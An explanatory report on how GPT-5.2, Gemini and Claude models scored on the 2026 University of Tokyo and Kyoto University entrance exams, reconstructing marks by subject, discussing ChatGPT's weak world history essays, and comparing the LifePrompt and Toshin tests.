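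A candidate could know all the relevant facts and still answer this badly. For example, a candidate might write only that Congo became independent from Belgium in June 1960 and that the mining province of Katanga broke away 11 days later. A good answer would also explain that Belgium had trained very few Congolese to run a state and that Belgian companies wanted to keep control of Katanga's mines. The new government therefore lost much of its revenue almost as soon as it took office. The same explanation leads into the second part of the question, because many former colonies depended on exporting a few raw materials after independence.

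The shorter questions can also require more than recall. The second question in the same earlier paper was about books. Two parts asked how the slow writing of a book, or its fate over later centuries, reflected the history of a religion or people. Another was about rulers' use of books to control society.

### How graders mark an essay like this

Kyushu University's model answer to its 2026 world history essay makes the graders' complaint about logical connections easier to understand. Kyushu is another national university, and the essay was worth 30 marks. According to the university's statement of aims, candidates had to understand how Britain's overseas trade developed, as the background to growing consumption there in the 18th century, and explain it using the given keywords.

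Graders of Japanese essays usually list the points a good answer should contain, then add marks for each one they find. Kyushu's model answer could be split into six points, though its graders may have divided it differently.

| Point | Facts | Connection between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking the Dutch | The Navigation Acts, three Anglo-Dutch wars | These badly damaged Dutch trade, so British trade could grow quickly |
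| Trade with Asia | Trading posts in Indian ports, cotton cloth, tea | The imports made Asian goods fashionable |
| Atlantic colonies | Caribbean sugar, North American tobacco | The plantations needed labour, so Britain expanded the slave trade |
| Triangular trade | Guns and cloth, enslaved people, sugar and tobacco | Traders exchanged each cargo for the next |
| Wars with France | Over a century of wars, government bonds, the Seven Years' War | Profits from trade led to rivalry, and borrowing helped Britain win |
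| Effects abroad | Loss of population in Africa, single-crop colonies | The trade that enriched Britain kept these regions underdeveloped |

Here is a weak answer that uses many of the same facts:

*Britain passed the Navigation Acts and fought three wars against the Dutch. It had colonies in the Caribbean and North America and took part in the slave trade. It issued government bonds, fought France for more than a century and won the Seven Years' War.*

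Every statement in it is true, but it does not explain why any of these things happened or what they had to do with people in Britain buying more.

If each of the six points were worth 5 marks, with 2 for the facts and 3 for the connection, an essay with all the facts and no connections would earn 12 of 30 marks, or 40%. With 1 mark for the facts and 4 for the connection, it would earn 6, or 20%. Weak connections could therefore bring an essay down to about 25%, but only if the graders gave little credit for facts alone.

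The essay also has to be very compact. Kyushu's model answer covers all six points in 591 characters, or just under 100 per point, so a writer who uses 150 characters on background loses the space for about one and a half points.

### Does the 25% cover the whole paper?

News reports differ on what the 25% score covers. Asia Business Daily, which relays Nikkei's report, gives it as the score for world history as a whole subject. Kyodo News says that ChatGPT scored 25% on essay-style questions "in subjects like World History", which could mean only the essays, perhaps across several subjects.

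Nikkei's version is more likely to be right, because the newspaper took part in the study and its figures for Gemini are also for whole subjects. Kyodo's wording is hard to reconcile with the humanities total if it refers to more than one subject. By the rough calculation given earlier, ChatGPT earned about 157 marks in Japanese and its two optional subjects combined. If it had earned 25% in both options, or 30 marks in total, it would have needed 127 marks in Japanese, where the maximum is 120. Kyodo may have shortened a statement about world history, a paper that consists largely of essays.

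It matters whether 25% is the score for the whole paper or for the essays alone, because ChatGPT should have done well on the questions that ask only for a name or term. Suppose these were worth 10 of the 60 marks and it got them all right. If 25% is the score for the whole paper, it earned only 5 of the other 50 marks, or 10%. If 25% is the score for the essays alone, it earned 12.5 of those 50 marks and 37.5% of the whole paper.

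If Nikkei's account is right, the long essay can't have been the only problem. ChatGPT lost 45 marks. Even if the essay was worth half the paper and scored zero, ChatGPT would still have lost another 15 marks on the shorter questions.

### How the other models did in history

The other two models LifePrompt tested did much better. The history marks below are calculated from the percentages Asia Business Daily reported.

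| Model | World history | Japanese history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 25% (15 of 60) | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80% (48 of 60) | 70% (42 of 60) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not reported | Highest of the three |

Gemini, a model of the same generation, earned more than three times as many marks on the same paper, so language models in general were not limited to ChatGPT's level in early 2026. Claude must have scored above 70% in Japanese history, since it beat Gemini. The article doesn't give ChatGPT's Japanese history score but says that the model struggled with history subjects and Japanese at Tokyo.

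If ChatGPT had scored at Gemini's rate in world history, it would have earned 48 marks instead of 15. If world history was one of the two optional subjects that counted, this would have raised its humanities total from 452 to about 485 and its lead over the top admitted applicant from 18 marks to 51, about the same as its lead in science.

Gemini scored higher than ChatGPT in humanities at Tokyo. A 33-mark difference on one paper could easily explain that, but Gemini may also have been better at Japanese.

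Nikkei said the models performed differently because each has strengths that depend on its training data and characteristics. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain what went wrong with ChatGPT's answers.

### Was it missing knowledge?

This is unlikely, both because the graders said otherwise and because ChatGPT did well on the Common Test. It took 15 Common Test subjects in January, and its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese, according to Library Learning Space (2026). There are exactly 15 main Common Test papers: two in mathematics, two in English, four in science, three in history and geography, two in civics, and one each in Japanese and information. World history was therefore very probably among the subjects ChatGPT took, which would mean that it scored at least 90% on it.

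The same model seems to have taken both exams. GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026), a brief summary of Nikkei's report on the January test, identifies the model as GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Common Test candidates only have to recognise the right answer, while essay writers have to recall the facts unprompted. This difference matters a lot for people but should matter less for a large language model, which can usually produce a detailed account of any major event in a school textbook.

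### Was it the Japanese language?

The Japanese language is an even less convincing explanation. ChatGPT wrote long mathematical arguments for Japanese graders without trouble. It also scored about 90% in English, and Tokyo's English paper requires some answers in Japanese, including a short summary. Gemini also had to work in Japanese in world history.

To measure the effect of language, Jinnai (2026), in *JOR-Bench*, gave seven models 1,319 planning problems in both English and Japanese, such as how many full-time and part-time staff a firm should schedule. On average, the models were only 0.3 percentage points less accurate in Japanese. All seven were open models, most of them small, and a computer checked a single number at the end of each problem. The result suggests that models reason about as well in Japanese as in English, but it provides little evidence about how well they write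 essays.

Some of the errors are more relevant because they were failures to follow instructions. Each model was told to put its program in a marked block of code. Jinnai examined three models in detail on one of the five problem sets, and all three failed to do this more often in Japanese. The weakest model's failure rate rose from 38% to 48%. If GPT-5.2 also follows instructions a little less reliably in Japanese, it could be more likely to exceed a length limit. But the weakest model was tiny, and GPT-5.2 may not have the problem at all.

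### Did it misread the images?

ChatGPT may have misread an essay question, which could have lost it many marks. If it misread a date, it might have written about the wrong century, and if it overlooked a required term, it would have lost the marks for that term.

ChatGPT still scored about 90% in English, though, which also required reading a lot of text from images. Gemini's score is weaker evidence against misreading, because Gemini may be better at reading images. The graders' comments also suggest that ChatGPT didn't misread the questions. If it had answered a different question from the one on the page, they would probably have complained about relevance before logical connections. Misreading might explain a few lost marks, but probably not 45.

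### How much did length matter?

The marks that ChatGPT lost for length may not all have been in world history. Asia Business Daily mentions them straight after the world history score but doesn't say which subjects they were in.

How many marks an overlong essay loses depends on the penalty. A human candidate runs out of lines, but a typed answer can exceed the limit. A grader could then ignore everything after the 600th character, take off a few marks or reject the answer. Ignoring the excess could lose the model many marks if it drew its points together only at the end. Rejecting overlong answers could explain almost the whole result, since the remaining name-and-term questions might be worth 10 or 15 marks. However, the article describes deductions, and the graders evidently read the essays closely enough to criticise their logic.

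The two complaints may have had the same cause, since an essay that is both too long and poorly connected has probably used up its characters on extra facts. In Kyushu's example, a writer could give the dates of all three Anglo-Dutch wars and name several Caribbean islands, go over the limit, and still not explain why Britain became involved in the slave trade.

Toshin's test used typed text and stated the limits, which removed two of the possible causes, but Toshin did not publish a separate world history score. If Toshin counted both history papers and GPT-5.2 again got only 15 marks in world history, it would have needed about 86% across Japanese, English and Japanese history to reach its humanities total of more than 80%. On the same assumptions, it scored about 83% on those papers in LifePrompt's test, so another very low world history score is quite possible.

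### Why would a model that can write proofs struggle with an argument in history?

The best explanation comes from the graders, who said that ChatGPT did not build the argument the questions required. ChatGPT had just written six complete mathematical solutions, but building a historical argument differs from that in an important way.

A mathematics problem narrows down what belongs in the answer. An invalid step often leads to a contradiction or a wrong number, so a reasoning model can detect the mistake and try again. In a history essay, the writer has to choose, from hundreds of true statements that might be relevant, perhaps a dozen that explain the particular change in the question. A poor selection produces no similar sign of error, because the sentences are still fluent and accurate.

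Training on problems whose answers a program can check may have widened this difference, because a person or another model has to judge whether an essay explains the causes of a war. OpenAI hasn't said how much it trained GPT-5.2 on essays.

The models also seem to work less on history. In Toshin's test, they finished each history paper in one or two minutes, faster than any other subject. That is enough time to write out the answers, but it leaves little time to plan an essay, count the characters and rewrite it. Too little planning would also fit Toshin's finding that the models tended merely to summarise the source texts in Japanese history. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because all three models were fast.

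Chance may also have played a part. A world history paper has only a few substantial answers, so a model can lose a third of the marks by misinterpreting the long essay question. If LifePrompt ran ChatGPT only once, a second attempt might have scored 40% or 50%, but reaching Gemini's 80% would have taken a much larger improvement.

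## How did ChatGPT do on Kyoto University's exam?

ChatGPT scored 771 out of 885 for Kyoto's Faculty of Law and 1,176 out of 1,275 for its Faculty of Medicine, according to Kyodo News. The highest scores among admitted students were 734.91 in law and 1,098.25 in medicine, according to Kyoto University's *Guide Book 2027*, which also lists the maximum scores. The table converts the scores to percentages because Kyoto and Tokyo use different scales.

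| Exam | ChatGPT | Top admitted score | ChatGPT, % | Top admitted, % | Lead, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyoto, Medicine | 1,176 of 1,275 | 1,098.25 | 92.2 | 86.1 | 6.1 |
| Tokyo, science track | 503.59 of 550 | 453.60 | 91.6 | 82.5 | 9.1 |
| Kyoto, Law | 771 of 885 | 734.91 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 4.1 |
| Tokyo, humanities track | 452 of 550 | 434 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 3.3 |

ChatGPT's lead of almost 78 marks in Medicine was a smaller share of the marks available than its 50-mark lead in science at Tokyo. It was still a wide lead. The average successful applicant to Medicine scored 940.75, the best scored about 158 marks above that average, and ChatGPT scored about 235 above it.

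### Admission by faculty

Students apply to one of Kyoto University's ten faculties, and each faculty decides how much every subject counts. The university's 2026 application guide gives these marks for Law and for the medical course (the Faculty of Medicine also has a separate health sciences course).

| Part of the total | Law | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Test | 285 | 275 |
| Japanese | 150 | 150 |
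| Mathematics | 150 | 250 |
| Foreign language | 200 | 300 |
| History or geography, one subject | 100 | none |
| Science, two subjects | none | 300 |
| **Total** | **885** | **1,275** |

The weights vary by faculty. Mathematics makes up 20% of the second-stage marks in Letters and 46% on the science route into Economics. The Common Test is 32% of the total in Law, compared with 20% at Tokyo. Faculties share the same exam papers and rescale the marks, so LifePrompt needed only one set of ChatGPT's answers to calculate every faculty's total.

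Kyoto's exam generally has fewer questions than Tokyo's, and they need longer answers. Kyoto's humanities candidates take one history or geography subject in 90 minutes, while Tokyo's take two in 150. Kyoto's English exam relies heavily on translating substantial passages between Japanese and English. It has no listening section, so LifePrompt did not have to work around a recording as it did with Tokyo's exam. The mathematics papers for science candidates are more similar, with six problems in 150 minutes at both universities.

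Applicants to Medicine are also interviewed to assess whether they have the character and aptitude to become a doctor or medical researcher. The interview carries no marks, but applicants can fail because of it however well they do on the written papers. ChatGPT's 1,176 would therefore have put it first on marks but would not have guaranteed it a place.

### Did it come first in every faculty?

Asia Business Daily reports that ChatGPT beat the top admitted score in every faculty at Kyoto. The press accounts give its totals only for Law and Medicine, but the university's figures include the top admitted scores for the other faculties. Where a faculty has several routes or departments, the table uses the one whose top applicant earned the highest percentage.

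| Faculty | Full marks | Top admitted score | Top admitted, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 1,275 | 1,098.25 | 86.1 |
| Letters | 750 | 638.46 | 85.1 |
| Law | 885 | 734.91 | 83.0 |
| Economics (humanities route) | 850 | 696.62 | 82.0 |
| Science | 1,225 | 996.00 | 81.3 |
| Engineering (informatics) | 1,025 | 822.62 | 80.3 |
| Integrated Human Studies (humanities route) | 825 | 637.33 | 77.3 |
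| Agriculture | 1,050 | 787.40 | 75.0 |
| Pharmaceutical Sciences | 920 | 685.10 | 74.5 |
| Education (humanities route) | 915 | 659.55 | 72.1 |

Letters was probably the closest contest. Its best applicant did very well, and it gives less weight to mathematics, where ChatGPT had full marks. Applicants to Letters and Law take the same papers, so ChatGPT's Law score allows a rough estimate:

1. Start with the 771 marks in Law. Take away about 276 for the Common Test, assuming a score rate of 97%, and 150 for mathematics. That leaves 345 of the 450 marks in Japanese, English and history or geography.
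2. Letters counts English out of 150 instead of 200. If ChatGPT scored 90% in English, as it did at Tokyo, this removes 45 marks and leaves 300.
3. Add 100 for mathematics and about 242 for the Common Test. The total is about 642.

That is less than 4 marks above the best human score of 638.46. The estimate could easily be wrong by several marks, but it suggests that slightly stricter grading of the Japanese paper might have put a person first in Letters. The same calculation gives ChatGPT about 741 in Economics, 44 marks above the best human score.

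### The five perfect papers

ChatGPT got full marks on five papers across the two universities:

- science mathematics at Tokyo
- humanities mathematics at Tokyo
- science mathematics at Kyoto
- humanities mathematics at Kyoto
- chemistry at Kyoto

With 11 subjects at each university, these are five of 22.

Chemistry is the only one outside mathematics. *2026年度 京大化学 第1問〔問題編〕* (2026), a commentary on the first chemistry problem, says it is quite easy by Kyoto's standards and that applicants need to answer quickly and without mistakes. The problem is about metal sulfides. It describes zinc sulfide as a repeating cube with sulfide ions at the corners and face centres, and zinc ions in half of the gaps between groups of four sulfide ions.

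To work with that description, a candidate has to count the ions that belong to one cube. Eight cubes share each corner and two share each face, so a cube has 8 × 1/8 + 6 × 1/2 = 4 sulfide ions. It has eight of the gaps, and half of them is four zinc ions, which agrees with the formula ZnS. The problem also mentions that burning iron disulfide produces iron(III) oxide and a colourless, pungent gas. A well-prepared candidate would recognise the gas as sulfur dioxide and could write the reaction:

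4FeS₂ + 11O₂ → 2Fe₂O₃ + 8SO₂

Kyoto also tests whether candidates can draw structural formulas, which show how the atoms in a molecule are connected. A model that produces only text can write a simple one as CH₃CH₂OH, but branched or ring-shaped molecules are harder to write this way. Kawaijuku's graders evidently accepted whatever form ChatGPT used.

### A mathematics problem from both Kyoto papers

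The second problem was the same on the science and humanities mathematics papers and was worth 30 marks on each. It is about a regular tetrahedron OABC, a solid with four triangular faces, whose edges all have length 1. A point P can lie anywhere on the edge OA, including its ends. Candidates had to find every radius r for which the sphere centred at P does not touch or cross the edge BC, wherever P is.

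A full solution could go as follows.

1. The sphere meets BC exactly when some point Q on BC is at distance r from P. The task is therefore to find every possible distance PQ, because the radii that work are all the others.

2. Let t be the distance from O to P, so t runs from 0 to 1. The angle between OA and OB is 60°, and the cosine rule gives PB² = t² − t + 1. By symmetry, PC is the same length.

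3. Let M be the midpoint of BC. Since PB = PC, the line PM is perpendicular to BC, and Pythagoras' theorem gives PM² = PB² − 1/4 = t² − t + 3/4.

4. For a fixed P, the nearest point of BC is M and the farthest points are B and C. As Q moves from M to B, the distance PQ takes every value from PM to PB.

5. The expression t² − t is lowest at t = 1/2, where it equals −1/4, and highest at the two ends, where it equals 0. The shortest distance overall is therefore √(1/2) = √2/2, or about 0.707, and the longest is 1.

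6. Every distance between these also occurs. When P is the midpoint of OA, the distances run from √2/2 to √3/2. When P is at O, they run from √3/2 to 1. Together, these two positions cover the whole range.

The answer is 0 < r < √2/2 or r > 1.

A candidate could easily miss the second part of the answer. A sphere is only a surface, so when r is greater than 1, the whole edge BC lies inside it without touching it. Someone who pictured a solid ball would give only the small radii.

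Step 6 is easier to leave out because the final answer looks the same without it. Step 5 shows that radii below √2/2 or above 1 work, but not that every radius in between fails, since there could in principle be a gap among the distances. According to Kyoto University's statement of aims for the 2026 science mathematics paper, the questions test whether candidates handle necessary and sufficient conditions properly, even when the question asks only for a value. A grader following that aim would probably take off a few marks for a missing step 6, and ChatGPT lost no marks on either paper.

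The other five science problems covered differentiation, whole numbers, plane geometry, integration and probability. The university says it used the whole-number and probability problems to test whether candidates could reason correctly and write their reasoning down accurately.

### Where did it lose marks?

The press accounts give only the perfect subject scores for Kyoto. The totals still narrow down where ChatGPT lost marks, assuming that its Common Test score rate was about 97% in both faculties, and that chemistry was one of the two sciences in Medicine and counted for half of the 300 marks.

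| Part of the total | Law: marks lost | Medicine: marks lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Test | about 9 of 285 | about 8 of 275 |
| Mathematics | 0 of 150 | 0 of 250 |
| Chemistry | not required | 0 of 150 |
| Everything else | about 105 of 450 | about 91 of 600 |

For Law, everything else means Japanese, English and one history or geography subject. For Medicine, it means Japanese, English and the second science.

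If ChatGPT also scored 90% in English at Kyoto, it lost about 20 English marks in Law and 30 in Medicine. In Law, it would then have lost about 85 of the 250 marks for Japanese and history or geography. In Medicine, it would have lost about 61 marks across Japanese and the second science, probably mostly in Japanese, since ChatGPT was strong in science. If it scored 95% in the second science, it would have scored about 64% in Japanese.

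A model can make little use of prior knowledge in Kyoto's Japanese paper. According to the university's aims for the 2026 science-track paper, the first passage was about writing on love and the words people use for it. Candidates had to summarise why the author had struggled with the word "love", explain why the author was uneasy about vocabulary that had grown to fit foreign culture, and work out from several similar phrases what the author thought about expressing things in words. Answers had to be clear and concise, so much of the difficulty lay in deciding what to include, as in Tokyo's world history essays.

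History probably lowered ChatGPT's score less at Kyoto than at Tokyo. It makes up 17% of the second-stage marks for Kyoto's Law faculty, while history and geography make up 27% on Tokyo's humanities track. Kyoto's world history paper usually gives about 60 of its 100 marks to names, terms and other short answers, and the rest to two essays of up to 300 characters. No account includes which subject LifePrompt used, but if it was world history, ChatGPT would have scored 70 by earning all the short-answer marks and a quarter of the essay marks.

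ChatGPT's percentage in Law was 5 points higher than on Tokyo's humanities track, but the different weights seem to be enough to explain the gap, so it may not have answered Kyoto's questions any better. If it had scored at the same rates as at Tokyo (about 65% outside mathematics and English, by the earlier estimate), it would have earned about 494 second-stage marks under Law's weights. Adding 276 for the Common Test gives 770, one mark below its actual score, though such a close match is partly luck.

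## How did Gemini and Claude do, and does a second test agree?

In LifePrompt's test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 out of 550 on Tokyo's science track, seven marks behind ChatGPT and more than 42 ahead of the top admitted applicant. Gemini beat ChatGPT on the humanities track. Asia Business Daily doesn't give Gemini's humanities total, or any total for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It reports only that Claude scored above the pass mark in every category, including Science III at Tokyo and the Faculty of Medicine at Kyoto.

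| Exam | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Top admitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo, science track | 503.59 | 496 | Passed, no total reported | 453.60 |
| Tokyo, humanities track | 452 | More than 452 | Passed, no total reported | 434 |
| Kyoto, Law | 771 | Not reported | Passed, no total reported | 734.91 |
| Kyoto, Medicine | 1,176 | Not reported | Passed, no total reported | 1,098.25 |

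Gemini got full marks on three mathematics papers. The two universities set four between them, so it lost marks on only one. Claude got full marks in physics at Tokyo, which ChatGPT did not, although ChatGPT's score of over 90% means that Claude's advantage was less than 6 marks out of 60. (Asia Business Daily refers to the "Department of Physics", but applicants to Tokyo don't sit exams for a department, so it must mean the physics paper.)

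None of the accounts reports a perfect mathematics score for Claude. A lower score would fit Epoch AI's results for a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, where GPT-5.2 scored 32% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5%. Those problems are far harder than Tokyo's, so the results can't show how many marks Claude lost, but they make it plausible that Claude fell behind in mathematics.

### Did all three models beat the best applicants?

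Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) claims that "All three AI models beat every human applicant." The published results don't support this for Claude. The article itself reports only that Claude exceeded the passing thresholds and got full marks in physics.

An applicant can pass with a score far below the top one. In the University of Tokyo's 2025 figures for Science III, 104 marks separated the lowest and highest successful totals. Claude probably finished below the top applicant to Science III in 2026, because Asia Business Daily credits only OpenAI and Google with beating that applicant's score. Claude may have beaten the top score in another category.

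The claim is right for Gemini at Tokyo, at least against admitted applicants. Its totals were higher than the best human totals on both tracks, and those tracks cover all six categories. Gizchina makes the claim about both universities, but no account compares Gemini with the top applicants at Kyoto.

The mistake may have come from a loose reading of Nikkei, which wrote that all the models performed at the level of top candidates for the University of Tokyo. By most standards, that description includes someone who barely gets into Science III.

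### How close was Gemini to ChatGPT?

ChatGPT's seven-mark lead in science came almost entirely from the Common Test. Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*, which relays Nikkei's January report, gives overall Common Test scores of 96.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 91.4% for Gemini. On Tokyo's 110-mark scale, these become:

- ChatGPT: 0.969 × 110 = 106.59
- Gemini: 0.914 × 110 = 100.54

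The first figure supports the earlier estimate that ChatGPT earned 397 marks at the second stage. Gemini's 496 leaves about 396 for that stage, if the press dropped the decimals from 496.54. That would put the two models about one mark apart out of 440 on the papers applicants sat in February.

In humanities, Gemini would have started with the same six-mark disadvantage and still finished ahead, so it must have scored at least seven marks more than ChatGPT at the second stage, or about 353 of 440 against ChatGPT's 346. This estimate is less certain than the science one because LifePrompt may have counted different Common Test subjects for each track, and a model's scores vary by subject.

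### How did Toshin run its test?

The cram school Toshin gave Tokyo's second-stage papers to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 25 and 26, starting as soon as each day's exam ended. The Claude and Gemini models had come out that month, so they were one version newer than those LifePrompt tested.

Staff gave the models typed text, with images for the figures. If a question had no stated length limit, staff calculated one by allowing 30 characters per answer line. The models had no advance preparation because Toshin wanted to measure what they could do unaided.

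On the day of the exam, Toshin's subject teachers wrote model answers, allocated the marks and set grading criteria. They then graded the AI models' answers, giving partial credit. They were used to this work, but a scheme written in a few hours is more likely to contain a mistake or miss a valid alternative solution than one written over several weeks.

Toshin left out DeepSeek, a Chinese model, because its latest version dated from December 2025 and it had scored poorly in a preliminary test that year. The first reason is weak because GPT-5.2 also dated from December. The second is better, but neither test shows how Chinese models would have done on the 2026 papers.

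Like LifePrompt, Toshin has a commercial interest in AI doing well. It sells practice courses that use AI and supplies schools with a system that helps teachers mark essays and English compositions. But it has no obvious reason to favour one developer, since it intends to use several models according to their strengths.

### What did Toshin find?

All three models scored above 80% on both tracks. Claude ranked first on each track, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.2. Claude's best score was close to 90%, but Toshin did not say which track it came from or publish exact totals.

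To put these scores in context, Toshin noted that the lowest successful total is usually about 60% of the combined marks for the Common Test and second stage. The models did better than that comparison suggests. A score of 80% at the second stage is 352 marks, which by itself would have exceeded the lowest successful total in every category except Science III in 2025. To reach the Science III pass mark, a model would have needed only 17 more marks, equivalent to 152 out of 1,000 on the Common Test. (An applicant with such a low Common Test mark would not have got through to the second stage.)

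#### Mathematics and figures

All three models got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper. Toshin reported no such clean sweep in science.

The models struggled to read information from figures. Misreading a figure can lose more marks than being unable to draw one, because a model that starts from the wrong information may get the whole question wrong. Claude lost no marks on the humanities paper, so the drawing it could not produce was presumably on the science paper.

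#### Summaries in Japanese history

Tokyo's Japanese history paper gives candidates historical sources and asks them to write about the period. They have to turn what they read into the historical terms and ideas the examiner wants. Toshin found that the models tended to summarise the sources instead, and wondered whether the concrete details influenced the models too strongly.

Consider an invented question. The source records that a lord spent every other year in Edo, the shogun's capital, while his wife and heir lived there permanently. The question asks how the shogunate controlled the lords. A summary would be:

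*The lord lived in Edo every other year, and his wife and heir stayed there all the time.*

This is accurate but gets little credit because it only repeats the source. A stronger answer would go beyond the source by identifying the system as alternate attendance, explaining that the lord's family served as hostages, and adding that the journeys and second household used up money he could have spent on his domain.

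In LifePrompt's test, the graders made a related complaint that ChatGPT's world history answers had plenty of facts but didn't connect them well. Gizchina reports that LifePrompt's head, Satoshi Endo, thinks AI still can't process information in Japanese well enough for essay writing. That claim is too broad, because Gemini scored 80% on the same world history paper.

#### Answer times

Toshin doesn't say whether it used the Instant, Thinking or Pro version of GPT-5.2, but it very likely used one of the reasoning versions. The models took one or two minutes for each history paper and under 20 minutes for mathematics, whereas a model that answered immediately would probably have finished a six-problem mathematics paper in a minute or two. If Toshin used Thinking, as LifePrompt did, it may still have chosen a different level of reasoning effort.

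### Why do the two rankings differ?

The rankings disagree less than they seem to. Gemini beat GPT-5.2 in humanities in both tests. Their order in science differed between the tests, but Toshin counted only second-stage marks, and on those the two models were probably almost tied in LifePrompt's test. The table compares only second-stage marks, using the estimates above for LifePrompt.

| Model and track | LifePrompt, estimated | Toshin |
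| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, science | 90% | 80% to 90% |
| GPT-5.2, humanities | 79% | 80% to 90% |
| Gemini, science | 90% | Above GPT-5.2, below Claude |
| Gemini, humanities | At least 80% | Above GPT-5.2, below Claude |
| Claude, both tracks | Not reported | Highest of the three |

The main disagreement is therefore about Claude, which went from merely passing in LifePrompt's account to first place in Toshin's.

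The newer versions are the most likely reason. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which GPT-5.2 scores 155, Gemini 3 Pro 153 and Claude Opus 4.5 152. LifePrompt's science results would suggest the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on February 19, also scores 155, so Google had caught up by the time of Toshin's test. The differences are small, and the range around Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is about 153 to 163, so the index isn't precise enough to show which model should have won.

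A new version may not explain all of Claude's improvement. If Claude Opus 4.5 scored 453 in total in science, just below the top applicant, and 102 of those marks came from the Common Test, it would have had 351 marks, or 80%, at the second stage. If Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% in science, it gained about 36 marks. A gain that large is possible for a model released less than three months after its predecessor, but the other differences between the tests probably contributed.

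One of them is typed text, which helps a model that reads scanned Japanese badly more than one that reads it well, so it can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Stating the length limits could do the same, if some models tend to write too much. By the estimate above, GPT-5.2's humanities score was at least six marks higher in Toshin's test than in LifePrompt's, as one would expect with these difficulties removed. But its science score was slightly lower, so easier input can't have been the only difference.

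The graders matter in a more limited way, because strictness changes the models' order only when it affects one model more than the others. If Toshin's teachers were uniformly stricter than Kawaijuku's, all three models would have lost marks and their order would have stayed the same. But a grader who insists on a drawing penalises a model that gives only formulas, and a grader who cares about style may favour whichever model writes the tidiest Japanese.

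ChatGPT and Gemini were perhaps one mark apart in science, so running the same test again could easily have reversed their order by chance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of tasks that people find easy, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions in groups of four related questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% on a stricter measure that required them to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and closely related questions. Models can evidently get even a simple question right once and wrong the next time.

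A test in South Korea shows how little a ranking of AI brands can mean. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) reported how AI tools did on the country's November university entrance exam. A paid version of Claude, Opus 5.5, got all 74 English reading and mathematics questions right, and the free version of Perplexity got 71. Free ChatGPT answered all 28 English questions correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Jung cautioned that this was not a controlled ranking, because the timings, settings and use of tools differed. Someone who knew only the brand names would conclude that ChatGPT was bad at school mathematics, even though LifePrompt had announced its four perfect papers seven months earlier.

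### Which findings hold in both tests?

Every model passed in both tests, including for Science III. A different cram school graded each test, and one test used typed questions while the other used images, so neither one school's grading errors nor a problem with one input method can explain the result.

Toshin's test also supports ChatGPT's lead over the best human applicants, even though GPT-5.2 came last of the three models. Toshin published its results on March 3, before the university had announced its successful applicants, and did not compare the models with them. GPT-5.2 scored at least 352 marks at the second stage on each track. Adding the 106.59 marks from its Common Test result gives a total of at least 458.59.

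That is about 5 marks above the top admitted score in science and 24 above the one in humanities. GPT-5.2's totals were probably higher, since 80% was the minimum. In science, its lead could have been between about 5 and nearly 50 marks, so Toshin's test confirms that it outscored the top admitted applicant, but not that the gap was as large as LifePrompt reported. In humanities, even the minimum lead of 24 marks is larger than the 18 marks LifePrompt reported.

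Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is almost as secure. If it did no better on the Common Test than the older Gemini, it would have needed 354 marks at the second stage to beat the best science applicant, only two more than Toshin's minimum. It also finished ahead of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 has no Common Test result. If its second-stage score of nearly 90% was in science and came to 385 marks, it would have needed 63% on the Common Test to beat the same applicant.

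The tests also agree on mathematics. Both sets of graders gave GPT-5.2 full marks on Tokyo's mathematics paper for humanities applicants, the most direct confirmation available for any single subject. They agree less closely on history. Both sets of graders found answers that relied on information without doing enough with it, but LifePrompt's marks varied greatly between models, and Toshin did not publish marks by subject.

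Both sets of results also show that the models had trouble with figures, although LifePrompt's clearest evidence comes from the Common Test. According to Bursa, the models interpreted standard geometric shapes and graphs correctly in January but lost marks on questions about world maps. An irregular coastline has no simple formula, so a model has to recognise the shape itself.

Newer models still have this weakness. Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on their benchmark, which includes tasks as simple as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Extra reasoning improved the models' answers much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols. This may be why a model can work through a difficult proof and still misread the diagram beside it. Thinking for longer helps little if the model hasn't picked up the right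 details from the image.

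## How firm is the lead over human applicants, and what does it show?

ChatGPT would still have finished first on Tokyo's science track if Kawaijuku's graders had given it a sixth fewer marks outside mathematics. On the humanities track, a cut of about 7% would have put a human applicant first.

### How much stricter would the graders have to be?

The table leaves out the Common Test and mathematics, where graders have little room to disagree. The remaining second-stage marks are estimates based on ChatGPT's totals and a Common Test score of about 97%. The last column gives the share of those marks that stricter graders would have to deduct to cancel the lead.

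| Exam | ChatGPT's lead | Second-stage marks outside mathematics | Cut that cancels the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo, science track | 50 | about 277 of 320 | 18% |
| Kyoto, Medicine | 78 | about 659 of 750 | 12% |
| Kyoto, Law | 36 | about 345 of 450 | 10% |
| Tokyo, humanities track | 18 | about 265 of 360 | 7% |

If the universities had given ChatGPT 5% fewer marks than Kawaijuku did, it would still have led in all four comparisons. With a 10% cut, it would have lost its lead in humanities at Tokyo and led in Law by only a mark or two. With a 15% cut, it would have led only in science at Tokyo.

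Two sets of graders could plausibly differ by 5% to 10% in Japanese or history, but this is less likely in physics, where most of the credit depends on getting the right equations and values. Fewer of the marks behind the science lead depend on a grader's judgement, which also makes that lead more credible.

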